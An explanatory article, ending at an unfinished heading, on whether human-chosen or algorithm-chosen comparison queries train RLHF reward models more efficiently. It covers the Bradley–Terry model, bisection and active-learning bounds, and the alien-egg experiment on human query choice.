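# Human-selected and machine-selected comparison queries in preference learning: which is more efficient?

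## Who chooses the comparison, and what efficiency means

Preference learning trains a machine on people's judgments of which of two things is better. Engineers use it when nobody can write a formula for what the machine should do. Few people could specify a backflip or a helpful answer in equations, but most can pick the better of two attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model, and optimising a policy against it. The reward model is a statistical model that uses the preferences to give each option a score, with higher scores for the options people prefer. The policy is the rule by which the machine picks its actions, and training adjusts it to choose actions that score well.

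Each question a person is asked during preference learning is a query, and there are far more possible queries than anyone has time to answer. Queries can be chosen at random, by an algorithm, or by the person answering them. It is not settled which method produces a good reward model with the least human effort, partly because "good" and "effort" can each be measured in more than one way.

### From comparisons to a reward model

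In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single leg with three hinges, to do backflips without writing down what a backflip is. At first the robot moved more or less at random. A program cut its movements into clips of one to two seconds and showed a person two at a time. The person said which clip was closer to a backflip, that the two were equally good, or that she could not compare them, in which case the program dropped the pair. The reward model was adjusted to fit all the answers so far, the robot trained on the new scores, and its latest attempts supplied the next clips. After 900 queries, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move.

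The link between scores and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) is the score of clip A and r(B) the score of clip B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. People should pick A about 73 times in 100. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when A scores 3 points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

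Fitting the model means working from recorded answers back to scores. For each answer, the training program computes the probability that the current scores gave to it and assigns a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. If the person picked A in the example, the penalty is 0.31; if she picked B, it is 1.31. The program then adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a clip's score is the sum of the scores of its individual moments, so a judgment about a two-second clip is turned into a reward for each moment in it. They also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even on obvious cases. This limits the predicted probability of any answer to 95%, however far apart the scores are.

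Even when many people answer, the reward model gives each option a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this score depends on how the raters' answers are pooled, including the sampling scheme, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Which comparisons people see can therefore affect what the reward model learns as well as how quickly it learns.

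### Three ways to pick a pair

A set of n options contains n(n−1)/2 different pairs, so ten clips give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 200 give 19,900. According to *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a round of feedback typically starts from 100 to 200 clips. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to answer an average query. At four seconds each, 19,900 pairs would take about 22 hours without breaks, and every round brings new clips to compare because the robot's behaviour changes with training. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

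People will answer only a small fraction of the pairs, and some pairs are much more informative than others. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. Early on, most clips show it falling over, and the obvious comparison is standing against lying on the ground. A reward model trained only on such comparisons will produce a robot that stands still. Training also requires less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still, so that the model learns to reward forward movement.

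The simplest way to choose a comparison is at random. For some of its robot tasks, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) draws two recordings at random from a dataset and then a random segment from each. Random selection takes almost no effort and needs no model, and it is the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat.

An algorithm can choose instead, usually by looking for pairs on which the current model is uncertain. This is called active learning, in which each new query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show, and kept the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation to choosing pairs by the expected value of the answer, which they would have preferred.

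The person can also choose the comparison. Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface that shows all the clips of a round in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user browses the chart, puts clips into two groups, and says which group is closer to the goal. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), the person makes the options herself. She teaches the robot by dragging a fork, a knife and a cup into two table settings, a better one and a worse one.

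Real systems mix human and machine selection. The circular chart also has grey lines marking the comparisons an algorithm suggests, and Kompatscher and colleagues told participants in their user study to follow these suggestions two-thirds of the time. A result for "human-selected" queries may therefore reflect both a person's choices and an algorithm's, and the proportion is worth checking.

### Learner, teacher, respondent

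Whether people choose queries well depends a good deal on what they know when they choose.

A learner asks questions to find out an answer they don't know. In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues told 33 students that computer-drawn shapes were alien eggs. Spiky eggs mostly hatched snakes, smooth eggs mostly hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape that marked the boundary between them. Some students picked which egg to hatch next, while others were shown eggs picked at random or by an algorithm. The computer stored the true boundary and supplied the answers, some of them deliberately wrong.

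A teacher already knows the answer and picks examples to get it across. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can matter with a problem very like the eggs. The task is to find a threshold between 0 and 1, to within 0.001, when all answers are correct. With random examples, this takes on the order of 1,000. A learner who picks her own questions, and halves the remaining interval each time, needs about ten. A teacher needs two, one just below the threshold and one just above it, and would still need only two for ten times the precision.

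A respondent only answers questions. People mostly have this role in the literature on active learning. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes an algorithm that sends its questions to an "oracle", such as a human annotator, who supplies the labels. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues were also respondents, since they could only state preferences.

In the classic experiments on how well people choose queries, including those with alien eggs, the participants were the learners. Someone who picks comparisons to train a reward model is closer to a teacher, because the machine does the learning and the person has at least some idea of what it should learn. The laboratory results therefore only partly apply. They can show whether people recognise an informative question when they are uncertain themselves, but a trainer has to work out what the machine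 has not yet learned.

That problem can remove much of the teacher's advantage. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated a teacher that knew both the goal and the exact state of the learning machine. It needed about 0.8 rounds per feature of the task, half the 1.6 needed by an algorithm that chose its own queries. When four simulated teachers took turns without knowing what the others had taught, the figure rose to 1.1. The paper doesn't establish whether real people keep any of the advantage. Its 101 participants also completed blocks in which the algorithm chose the queries, but the published analysis omits those blocks.

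The word "teacher" also needs care because the teacher in Zhu and colleagues' example knows the target exactly, while people who train reward models often know their own preferences only in part. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. They accept that answers reflect stable preferences when the criterion is clear, the person held a view beforehand and the interface does not distort it. A comparison between a plainly good and a plainly bad response may well meet these conditions, but judgments of political neutrality or harm often do not. In their data, leaving out the least consistent annotators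 reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which fifty people compared pairs of AI responses. On some trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice in 91% of these trials, and many went on to justify the choice they had not made. This does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people can forget their reasons within a minute, especially with unfamiliar text. But it makes it hard to believe that annotators consult a fixed ranking in their heads.

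The experiments on human-selected comparisons mostly avoid this difficulty. Mirenzi and Admoni showed participants a picture of the correct table. Kompatscher and colleagues gave theirs a written rule that put movement to the right first and used height to break ties. Both groups were closer to the ideal teacher than most people who train a reward model in practice, so the results may overstate how efficient human choice is. Browsing the options may also help people find out what they want, which would favour human choice, but a study that gives participants the goal in advance cannot detect this.

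### Four measures of efficiency

Claims that one method is "more efficient" than another usually rest on one of four quantities.

Accuracy per query is how accurate the reward model is after a given number of queries. Accuracy can mean the share of new comparisons the model predicts correctly, or how close its scores are to the true reward. Measuring that closeness requires knowing the true reward, which is why much of the evidence comes from simulated robots and games, where the experimenter knows it and hides it from the learning system.

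Accuracy per minute of human time accounts for the fact that some questions take longer to answer. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length, the time people took to answer rose in step with clip length. Longer clips are therefore more efficient per query but may be no more efficient per hour of human time. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The same five hours would cost much more if the answers had to come from physicians, so saving human time would matter more.

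Time in minutes also doesn't measure how tiring the work is, and some studies survey participants about that separately. In *CRED* (2026), an algorithm designs comparisons of robot movements. The 25 participants in its user study found these queries easier to judge and less mentally demanding than those of the competing methods. Users in Kompatscher and colleagues' study rated the circular chart more efficient than ordinary pairs but harder to use.

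The error rate is the share of answers that contradict the true reward. Ten experts who used both of Kompatscher and colleagues' interfaces were wrong in 10.8% of their preferences with the chart and 12.8% with ordinary pairs. A low error rate doesn't necessarily mean the comparisons are useful, because someone who only compares a standing robot with a fallen one will make hardly any mistakes but will teach the robot to stand still.

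The fourth measure is the quality of the final policy. This is what the trainer wants, but it is the noisiest of the four measures because the outcome of reinforcement learning varies a good deal from run to run. In the same study, the experts gave 86.7% more preferences in equal time with the chart, and the resulting robots earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 without it. The study had ten participants, and Kompatscher and colleagues did not claim that the difference in reward was statistically significant.

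Wu's work on corrupted answers suggests that the four need not move together. He flipped a growing share of the labels in a preference dataset and retrained the reward model each time. For the smaller of his two models, flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses. Yet the share of comparisons the model predicted correctly barely moved at first, and it stayed above 61% even with 30% of the labels flipped. Meanwhile, using the corrupted model to pick the best of several responses brought less and less improvement. A method of choosing queries could similarly harm or improve a reward model with little change in its accuracy.

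Which method is more efficient can depend on what counts as a unit of feedback. When a person compares two groups of clips, the software turns her one answer into several pairwise preferences. Kompatscher and colleagues simulated this with an algorithm choosing the groups. With 400 comparisons for each method, groups gave about 1,200 preferences on average and ordinary pairs gave 400. The policies trained on groups scored 41% higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the number of preferences was held equal instead, groups did significantly worse than pairs, with a mean normalised reward of about zero against 0.58, so each preference from a group comparison was less useful for training.

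## Theory: how much a good choice of queries can gain

In the best case, well-chosen queries reduce error exponentially faster than random ones. The standard example is finding a threshold θ between 0 and 1 by asking of one point after another whether θ lies above or below it. Castro and colleagues used this problem in their alien-egg experiment with students because theorists had already worked out how fast a learner can find θ with and without choosing its queries.

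### Bisection

Suppose first that every answer is correct. After n random queries, the learner knows that θ lies between the nearest queried points on either side of it. The n points cut the interval into n + 1 pieces. The piece containing θ is about 2/n long on average, which is longer than the average piece because θ is more likely to fall in a long one. Guessing the middle of that piece gives an average error of about 1/(2n), which is of order 1/n. Spacing the points evenly still gives an error of order 1/n. Castro and Nowak show in *Active Sensing and Learning* that an even grid is the best arrangement anyone can fix in advance, and its error can still be as large as 1/(2(n + 1)).

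Bisection uses each answer to pick the next question. The learner first queries 1/2, then 1/4 if θ is below 1/2 or 3/4 if it is above. Each answer halves the interval that can contain θ, so after n queries the interval has length 2^(−n) and its midpoint is off by at most 2^(−(n+1)). After ten queries the error is at most 1/2,048, compared with an average of about 1/20 after ten random queries. To become ten times more precise, the random learner needs ten times as many queries, while the bisecting learner needs only three or four more. No method can guarantee a smaller error than bisection, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^n cases.

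### Probabilistic bisection

Plain bisection cannot recover from a wrong answer. If θ is 0.25 and the first answer wrongly puts it above 0.5, all later queries fall in the wrong half. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong (label noise ε = 0.1), the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 35%.

Horstein published a solution in 1963, now called probabilistic bisection. His problem came from communication engineering. As *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes it, a sender wants to transmit a number over a noisy line, one bit at a time, and can see what the receiver got. Horstein's method never rules out any part of the interval. It keeps a probability for every possible value of θ and shifts that probability with each answer:

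1. Start with a prior, the learner's belief before any answers. If she knows nothing, the probability density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Query at the median, the point with half of the probability on each side.
3. Update the density by Bayes' rule. Multiply it by 2(1 − ε) on the side the answer points to and by 2ε on the other side.
4. Find the new median and query there. After the last answer, the median is the estimate of θ.

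For example, if θ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the two multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2. The first query is at 0.5. If the learner gets the correct answer, "below", the density rises to 1.8 on the left half and falls to 0.2 on the right half, which puts 90% of the probability below 0.5. The next query is at the new median, where 1.8x = 0.5, so x ≈ 0.278. This is slightly to the right of 0.25, where the next query would be under plain bisection, because probabilistic bisection allows for the first answer being wrong.

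Since θ is also below 0.278, the correct answer is again "below". The second update leaves the following densities.

| Part of the interval | Prior density | After first answer | After second answer | Share of probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.278 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 0.278 to 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2% |

The third query is at 0.5/3.24, or 0.154. If the second answer had wrongly been "above", the third query would have been at 0.401, but the region below 0.278 would still have had 10% of the probability. Three correct answers would then have brought the median back below 0.278, to 0.238. The mistake adds a few queries but does not make the search fail.

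The median is a good place to ask because both answers are equally likely there, given the learner's beliefs. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, Jedynak and colleagues proved that this choice minimises the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the final distribution. Waeber and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the estimate and θ shrinks exponentially. These proofs came long after Horstein's method, which Castro and Nowak describe as excellent in practice but hard to analyse. Castro and Nowak rely instead on a modified version that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974, which asks only about points on a grid.

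### What the two error bounds say

Castro and colleagues set a bound for passive learning beside one for active learning. For a learner who gets n random examples, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(1/4) · ((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε))^(2ε) · 1/(n + 1).

This is a floor under every passive method. However cleverly a method turns random examples into an estimate, there is some θ for which its average error is at least this large. For Burnashev and Zigangirov's algorithm, the expected error is at most

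2(√(1/2 + √(ε(1 − ε))))^n.

This is an upper bound on the average error of one active algorithm for every θ. Active learning has a proven advantage wherever this upper bound is below the lower bound.

With ε = 0.1, the floor is about 0.27/(n + 1) and the ceiling is about 2 × 0.894^n. The ceiling starts higher, drops below the floor at the 54th query, and is about 94 times lower than the floor at 100 queries. With ε = 0.4, it drops below the floor only after about 1,500 queries. The true advantage probably begins earlier, since neither bound is exact, but the theory depends heavily on reliable answers. The ceiling halves about every 6 queries at ε = 0.1, every 13 at ε = 0.2 and every 137 at ε = 0.4.

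Castro and Nowak derive the formula by dividing the interval into small bins and tracking the odds against the bin that contains θ. On average, each query multiplies these odds by at most 1/2 + √(ε(1 − ε)), whatever happened before. The chance that the estimate is more than one bin's width from θ after n queries is therefore at most this factor to the power n, divided by the width of a bin. Narrower bins make the estimate more precise but a miss more likely. Choosing the width that balances the two produces the formula's outer square root and factor of 2.

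The proof also requires cautious updates. When 10% of answers are wrong, the best setting updates as if 25% were. Partly because of this caution, the bound is too pessimistic when there is little noise. At ε = 0 the bound halves once every two queries, although plain bisection halves the error with every query. Castro and colleagues nevertheless compared their students' performance with the bound's decay constant, the rate λ in an error that falls as e^(−λn).

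### From a threshold to a preference

A preference between two goals has the same structure. Suppose a person judges the routes of a delivery robot, and her reward for a route is

w · speed + (1 − w) · safety,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the machine has to learn. Route A is faster by a points, and route B is safer by b points. She prefers A when w · a is greater than (1 − w) · b. Collecting the terms in w gives w(a + b) > b, or

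w > b/(a + b).

Every pair that trades speed against safety therefore tests whether w exceeds a threshold t = b/(a + b), which depends only on the pair. If A is 3 points faster and B is 7 points safer, t is 0.7, and a person who chooses A gives speed a weight above 0.7. If A is both faster and safer, everyone chooses A and we learn nothing about w.

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* applies bisection to a similar trade-off. A doctor may consider a missed disease worse than a false alarm but be unable to say how much worse. Asking the doctor to compare diagnostic programs with different error patterns can determine this, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

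Suppose the true weight is 0.3 and the trainer wants to narrow it down to an interval 0.02 wide. For now, we assume all answers are correct.

With random pairs, the interval around w is about 2/n wide, so the trainer needs roughly 100 queries. This assumes that the thresholds are spread evenly and every pair involves a trade-off. If speed and safety are unrelated, one route is better on both in half of all pairs, and the trainer needs about 200 queries.

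Bisection needs six queries. It tests 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.281 and 0.297, which leaves an interval of width 1/64, or about 0.016.

Someone who already knows w needs only two queries. She picks one pair with a threshold of 0.29, such as a route 7.1 points faster against one 2.9 points safer, and prefers the faster route. She picks a second pair with a threshold of 0.31, such as 6.9 points faster against 3.1 points safer, and prefers the safer route. Only weights between 0.29 and 0.31 fit both answers.

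The figure of two is the teaching dimension of thresholds on a grid, a quantity that Goldman and Kearns studied in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995). The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the smallest number of labelled examples needed to rule out every rule in the class except the target, when the target is the hardest one to teach. For thresholds, it stays at two however fine the grid is.

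Someone who knew that her weight was exactly 0.3 could type it in. A trainer who does not know it has to judge the pairs, and the two ideal pairs are very hard to judge because the options in each are nearly tied.

The Bradley–Terry model can quantify this difficulty. The difference in reward between A and B is (a + b)(w − t), which for the first pair is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1, so the model predicts that she will choose A only 52.5% of the time. She would have to judge the pair about 1,100 times for the majority of her answers to be right with 95% probability. Bisection has the same difficulty as it gets closer to w. If a + b = 10 throughout, the first answer is correct 88% of the time, the sixth only 51%, and all six together about 5%.

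Pairs with larger differences are easier to answer. A choice between a route 71 points faster and one 29 points safer has the same threshold of 0.29, but the difference in reward is now 1, so the person chooses A 73% of the time. Being close to the threshold is only part of what makes a query good. Stanford recommends a measure that favours pairs where the model is uncertain but the person can answer clearly.

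### Noise near the threshold

The exponential bound assumed that every answer has the same chance of being wrong, but answers to near-ties are wrong more often. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2008) analyzes this case. It describes the noise by a number κ, which measures how quickly answers become reliable as the query moves away from the threshold. At κ = 1, answers stay better than chance by a fixed margin right up to the threshold, and active learning has its exponential rate. At κ = 2, reliability falls linearly to chance at the threshold. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, since errors in measuring the options are enough to produce it.

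The Bradley–Terry model is also a case of κ = 2, since its probability changes almost linearly around a tie. For κ = 2, Castro and Nowak find that the excess risk, the rate of wrong predictions beyond that of the best possible rule, falls no faster than 1/n with active learning and n^(−2/3) with random examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 chosen queries then match about 32,000 random ones, which is a large saving but not an exponential one. As κ grows further, the two rates approach each other because answers near the threshold contain less and less information.

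Even this may overstate the gain for a reward model. Castro and Nowak's passive learner is not given the exact curve that links distance from the threshold to reliability. A reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry curve, so it can also learn from how often people choose each option in pairs far from the threshold. If random comparisons vary enough, the error in the weights then follows a square-root law, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

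Choosing the comparisons well does not change that law. A Stanford result covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With active selection and d quantities to estimate, the error is of order d/√n, which is the best possible rate. A good choice of queries can still make the error several times smaller at every n, and in practice this may be most of the benefit.

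### Many dimensions

With a single trade-off, all possible weights lie on a line. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) points out that Horstein's method depends on the natural order that the possible answers and queries share in this case. With several features, there is no single midpoint to ask about.

The number of queries needed depends on the shape of the boundary between "prefer A" and "prefer B". If the boundary can bend freely, the learner has to trace a whole surface. For such boundaries in d dimensions, Castro and Nowak give an error of order n^(−1/d) for passive learning and a best possible rate of n^(−1/(d−1)) for active learning. In two dimensions this is still a big improvement, from 1/√n to 1/n. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many queries with passive learning and 512 times as many with active learning, both of which are impractical.

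Flat boundaries are much easier to learn. A reward that is a weighted sum of features produces a flat boundary, called a linear separator, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) reviews the most encouraging result. If the boundary passes through the origin and the data are spread evenly over a sphere, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, as in bisection.

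The result fails if the boundary may lie anywhere. In Dasgupta's example, the points lie on a circle, and all are positive except those in one slice containing 1% of the data. The circle has room for 100 such slices, and a query in one doesn't help the learner choose among the other 99. The learner must test about half of them to have an even chance of finding the negative one, and no strategy does substantially better than choosing queries at random. If the smaller class covers 20% of the circle instead, about five random queries will find an example of it, and bisection can then locate both ends of its slice.

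In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), Dasgupta shows that for any pool of m points on the circle, some separators require all m labels, but the average over all separators that the pool can distinguish is only of order log m. Other kinds of rule are hard to learn even on average. For example, if a person likes exactly two items in a pool of 80, finding them takes at least ten queries on average with any strategy.

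*The true sample complexity of active learning* argues against reading such lower bounds too pessimistically, because active learning often gives exponential improvements in the limit. In the circle example, finding a 1% slice takes on the order of 100 queries, but this search is needed only once, and each further gain in precision then takes few queries. The argument is sound but less helpful to a trainer limited to 200 comparisons, since the initial search may use half of them.

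In principle, comparisons avoid the hard case. Swapping A and B reverses the difference between them and should reverse the answer, so for a linear reward the boundary passes through the origin. But a person who tends to favour the option on the left shifts the boundary away from the origin. A lopsided pool can also make the search hard. In another of Dasgupta's examples, all the points have the same value on one coordinate, and the search is as hard as in the earlier case even though the boundary passes through the origin.

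A teacher who knows where the slice is doesn't have to search for it. She can teach it with four points, one just inside and one just outside each end, however narrow it is. Her advantage over an algorithm is therefore greatest when a preference has a rare exception she knows about. For example, someone who likes short answers except to medical questions can show a medical question straight away, while an algorithm may need many queries to find one. Teaching that there is no exception is harder, because she would have to show an example from every slice where there could be one, which would take about as many queries as the algorithm needs.

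### A limited pool

Bisection also assumes that the learner can ask about any point. In preference learning, the available options limit the possible thresholds. Ten routes make 45 pairs, and if speed and safety are unrelated, only about 22 of these involve a trade-off. Their thresholds leave an interval around w about 0.09 wide on average. Neither a person nor an algorithm can reach 0.02 by choosing queries from such a pool. Bisection would run out of useful pairs after about five queries.

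A larger pool helps, sometimes a great deal. Dasgupta adds a small share of different points to his lopsided example, and these make fast search possible again. But if they make up one point in 10,000, the pool needs on the order of 10,000 unlabelled points to be likely to contain one, so keeping the number of labels small requires a large pool.

The alternative is to construct the ideal pair. Dasgupta notes that artificial queries can be so unnatural that they bewilder people, and that they may provide little information about the cases the machine will have to handle. People should find pairs they make themselves less confusing, since they are unlikely to build options they cannot understand.

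Finding the best query in a given pool is difficult too. Most algorithms use a greedy rule, choosing the query that divides the remaining possibilities most evenly. Dasgupta proves that, for N equally likely possibilities, the rule needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many queries as the best strategy, or about 28 times as many for 1,000 possibilities. The rule can do worse when some possibilities are much more likely than others. Dasgupta constructs a case with 201 possibilities in which the best strategy averages fewer than 3 queries and the greedy rule averages at least 50.

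Practical algorithms often do very well with the first few labels and then fall behind random selection. Castro and Nowak take this as a sign that the early labels have misled the algorithms.

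## Laboratory experiment: human learning speed against the bisection bound

An algorithm can approach these theoretical rates because it remembers every answer and recalculates its probabilities exactly. People do neither, so we cannot predict from theory alone how much they gain by choosing their own queries. Castro and colleagues measured this gain in their alien-egg experiment. To their knowledge, nobody had previously quantitatively compared people who learn a category by choosing queries with people who learn it by watching.

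Psychologists had long disagreed about whether people choose good queries. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from experiments with rules of the form "if p then q". People testing such a rule often check whether cases of q are also p, and neglect the cases of not-q that could refute it. Other researchers replied that those who drew this conclusion had misjudged what the participants were trying to find out, and that people choose very well under a better analysis of the task. The disagreement was hard to settle without an agreed standard for a good query. Castro and colleagues used the threshold problem because it has one.

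### The egg-hatching task

Each egg was a three-dimensional shape on a screen, with a position X between 0 (spiky, mostly snakes) and 1 (smooth, mostly birds). Several aspects of the shape changed together along this scale in steps of about 0.003, which are far too small to see. A pilot study put the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that people reliably detect, at about 0.06, so people could tell apart roughly 17 eggs along the scale.

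For each session the computer drew a new boundary θ at random between 1/16 and 15/16. It showed the wrong animal with probability ε when an egg hatched. Participants knew that the eggs varied along one dimension and that there could be exceptions. The paper does not report that they were told how common the exceptions would be.

Castro and colleagues divided the 33 students into three groups. Zhu, one of the experimenters, says in the talk *HAMLET* that the assignment was random. Thirteen students saw eggs drawn at random. Fourteen chose their own eggs by scrolling through the shapes with a mouse wheel, stopping at one and clicking "hatch". The remaining six saw eggs picked by Burnashev and Zigangirov's version of probabilistic bisection. The experimenters made this group smaller because performance in this condition had varied much less in pilot studies. For participants who could not choose,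 a short animation turned each egg smoothly into the next to resemble scrolling.

After some practice, each participant completed five sessions of 45 queries, with one session at each noise level (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4), in random order. After every third query, she scrolled from the middle of the scale to the egg she thought marked the boundary and submitted it, without getting feedback. Her error was the distance between this guess and θ, measured 15 times per session.

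The program also returned the display to its starting shape after every three queries. Castro and colleagues did this to stop participants from just searching around the egg on the screen. The reset also meant that participants had to remember the shape at the boundary and find it again, whereas the algorithm stored the boundary as a number.

### Chosen queries against random ones

At low noise, participants who chose their queries soon made better guesses than those who saw random queries, and they kept this lead to the end of the session. The lead shrank as noise increased, and at the highest noise level the two groups were indistinguishable.

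The random group learned much more slowly than an ideal passive learner, whose error falls as 1/n. With error and n both on logarithmic scales, that is a straight line with a slope of −1. The group's slope was much shallower at every noise level, and at 0.1 and 0.2 it did not differ significantly from zero, so the group showed no detectable improvement between the third query and the 45th.

When all answers are correct, a perfect learner needs about eight random queries, or about three with bisection, to reduce the average error to 0.06, the limit of what participants could see. A perfect learner with ordinary eyesight would therefore gain from choosing queries only in the first ten or so. Noise would make the gain last somewhat longer, but probably not for 45 queries. The choosers' lead in the experiment lasted because the passive participants made poor use of their examples.

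Memory is a likely reason. Random eggs come from all over the scale, and the learner has to remember the smoothest one that hatched a snake and the spikiest one that hatched a bird, while most of what she sees is irrelevant. A learner who chooses her own eggs can stay near her current guess and has less to remember. The program that trains a reward model can go back to every recorded answer, so only the part of the human advantage that comes from better queries would carry over to it.

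The experiment cannot separate the two parts. Psychologists usually try to do so with a yoked design, which Gureckis and Markant (2012) describe in *Self-Directed Learning*. The experimenter records the queries that one participant chooses and shows the same sequence to another. Because both see the same data, any difference in what they learn must come from the act of choosing. Castro and colleagues called their third condition "Machine-Yoked", but an algorithm chose its queries, not another participant.

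Gureckis and Markant warn that even a true yoked comparison needs care. People who only watch may pay less attention, and a query that tests one person's hypothesis may be of little use to someone with a different one.

### The decay constants

The second comparison was between the decay constant of the human choosers' error and the one in the theoretical upper bound for Burnashev and Zigangirov's algorithm. If error falls as e^(−λn), its logarithm falls in a straight line with slope −λ. Castro and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the choosers' error against the number of queries, saw a straight line at each noise level, and took the human decay constant from its slope.

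The first two columns of constants below are theirs. The remaining columns follow from the constants and the formula for the bound.

| Label noise | Human decay constant | Bound's decay constant | Queries to halve error, human | Queries to halve error, bound | Bound on error after 45 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.347 | 22 | 2 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.166 | 17 | 4 | 0.001 |
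| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 19 | 6 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 23 | 13 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 140 | 137 | 1.6 |

Without noise, people needed about 22 queries to halve their error, while the bound implies two and exact bisection needs one. Castro and colleagues concluded that people who choose their queries learn exponentially fast, as the theory predicts for active learning, but with smaller decay constants than the theory allows, especially when there is little noise.

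Some of this slowness was reasonable. Participants in noise-free sessions did not know the sessions were noise-free, so they had reason to check answers that a bisecting algorithm would accept. Zhu labels two of their habits "nudge" and "just to be sure", which presumably mean moving the query by a small step and asking again about something already answered. But caution explains only a little of the gap, because someone who bisected and asked every question five times would still halve her error every five queries.

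The evidence that the decline was exponential is also weaker than it sounds, because it rests on how straight the plotted points look, and the paper reports no test against other curves. At zero noise the fitted line falls by a factor of 3.7 between the first guess and the last, but so would an error proportional to n^(−0.48). The two curves differ most around the 15th query, where the exponential one is about 50% higher. Averages over 14 people might reveal a difference of that size, but a roughly straight line over such a short range does not rule out polynomial learning.

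### What the bound means at high noise

People do not search as well as theory permits even when the task is hard, although the constants match at a noise level of 0.4. A few calculations that Castro and colleagues did not make show this.

The bound has the form 2e^(−λn), so it starts at 2, and at noise 0.4 it is still about 1.6 after 45 queries. The whole scale has a length of 1, so any guess would satisfy this bound. The bound drops below 1 only at the 137th query, three times the length of a session.

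A stricter comparison is with a participant who ignored the eggs and always submitted the middle shape. Their average error would be 7/32, or about 0.22, because θ was equally likely to be anywhere between 1/16 and 15/16. The bound falls below this figure after seven queries at zero noise, 43 at noise 0.2 and 436 at noise 0.4. Even at noise 0.2, the bound does not guarantee a lower error than the middle shape until the session is almost over.

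The constants at 0.4 match because both are close to zero. A decay constant of 0.005 means the error shrinks by a fifth over 45 queries, for example from 0.22 to 0.18. The paper gives no standard errors for its constants, and with 14 participants a decline that small is hard to distinguish from no learning.

The 0.005 bound is loose, so it is not the limit of what is possible. Castro and Nowak's *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* treats every estimate that misses θ by more than the width of one small bin as if it could be wrong by the whole interval, but most misses are much smaller.

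Information theory gives another benchmark, the fewest queries any method needs on average to find one position among N with a vanishing chance of error. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), this number is about log₂ N/(1 − H(p)). Here p is the label noise and H(p) is the entropy of an answer's error, which is 0 bits if answers are always right and 1 bit if they are coin flips. 1 − H(p) is therefore the most information, in bits, that the learner can get from one answer.

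At p = 0.4 this is 0.029 bits, which gives about 34 queries for each halving of the interval, compared with 137 under the bound. The limit of 34 concerns how often a search ends in the right place, and it applies to searches that may run longer when the answers are confusing. The bound concerns the average error after a fixed number of queries, which a few large misses can dominate. This difference explains part of the gap, but the bound's constant is clearly a poor standard for optimal search.

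The same calculation helps explain why choosing queries made no visible difference at the highest noise level. Forty-five answers at 0.029 bits each contain at most 1.3 bits, little more than one reliable yes or no. Identifying one of 17 distinguishable eggs takes about four bits, which means about 140 queries at this noise level, compared with 15 at a noise level of 0.2. Castro and colleagues were puzzled that noise harmed people so much, since in theory choosing should always bring some benefit. But at the highest noise level, the sessions were only about a third as long as even an ideal searcher would need.

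### What participants could see

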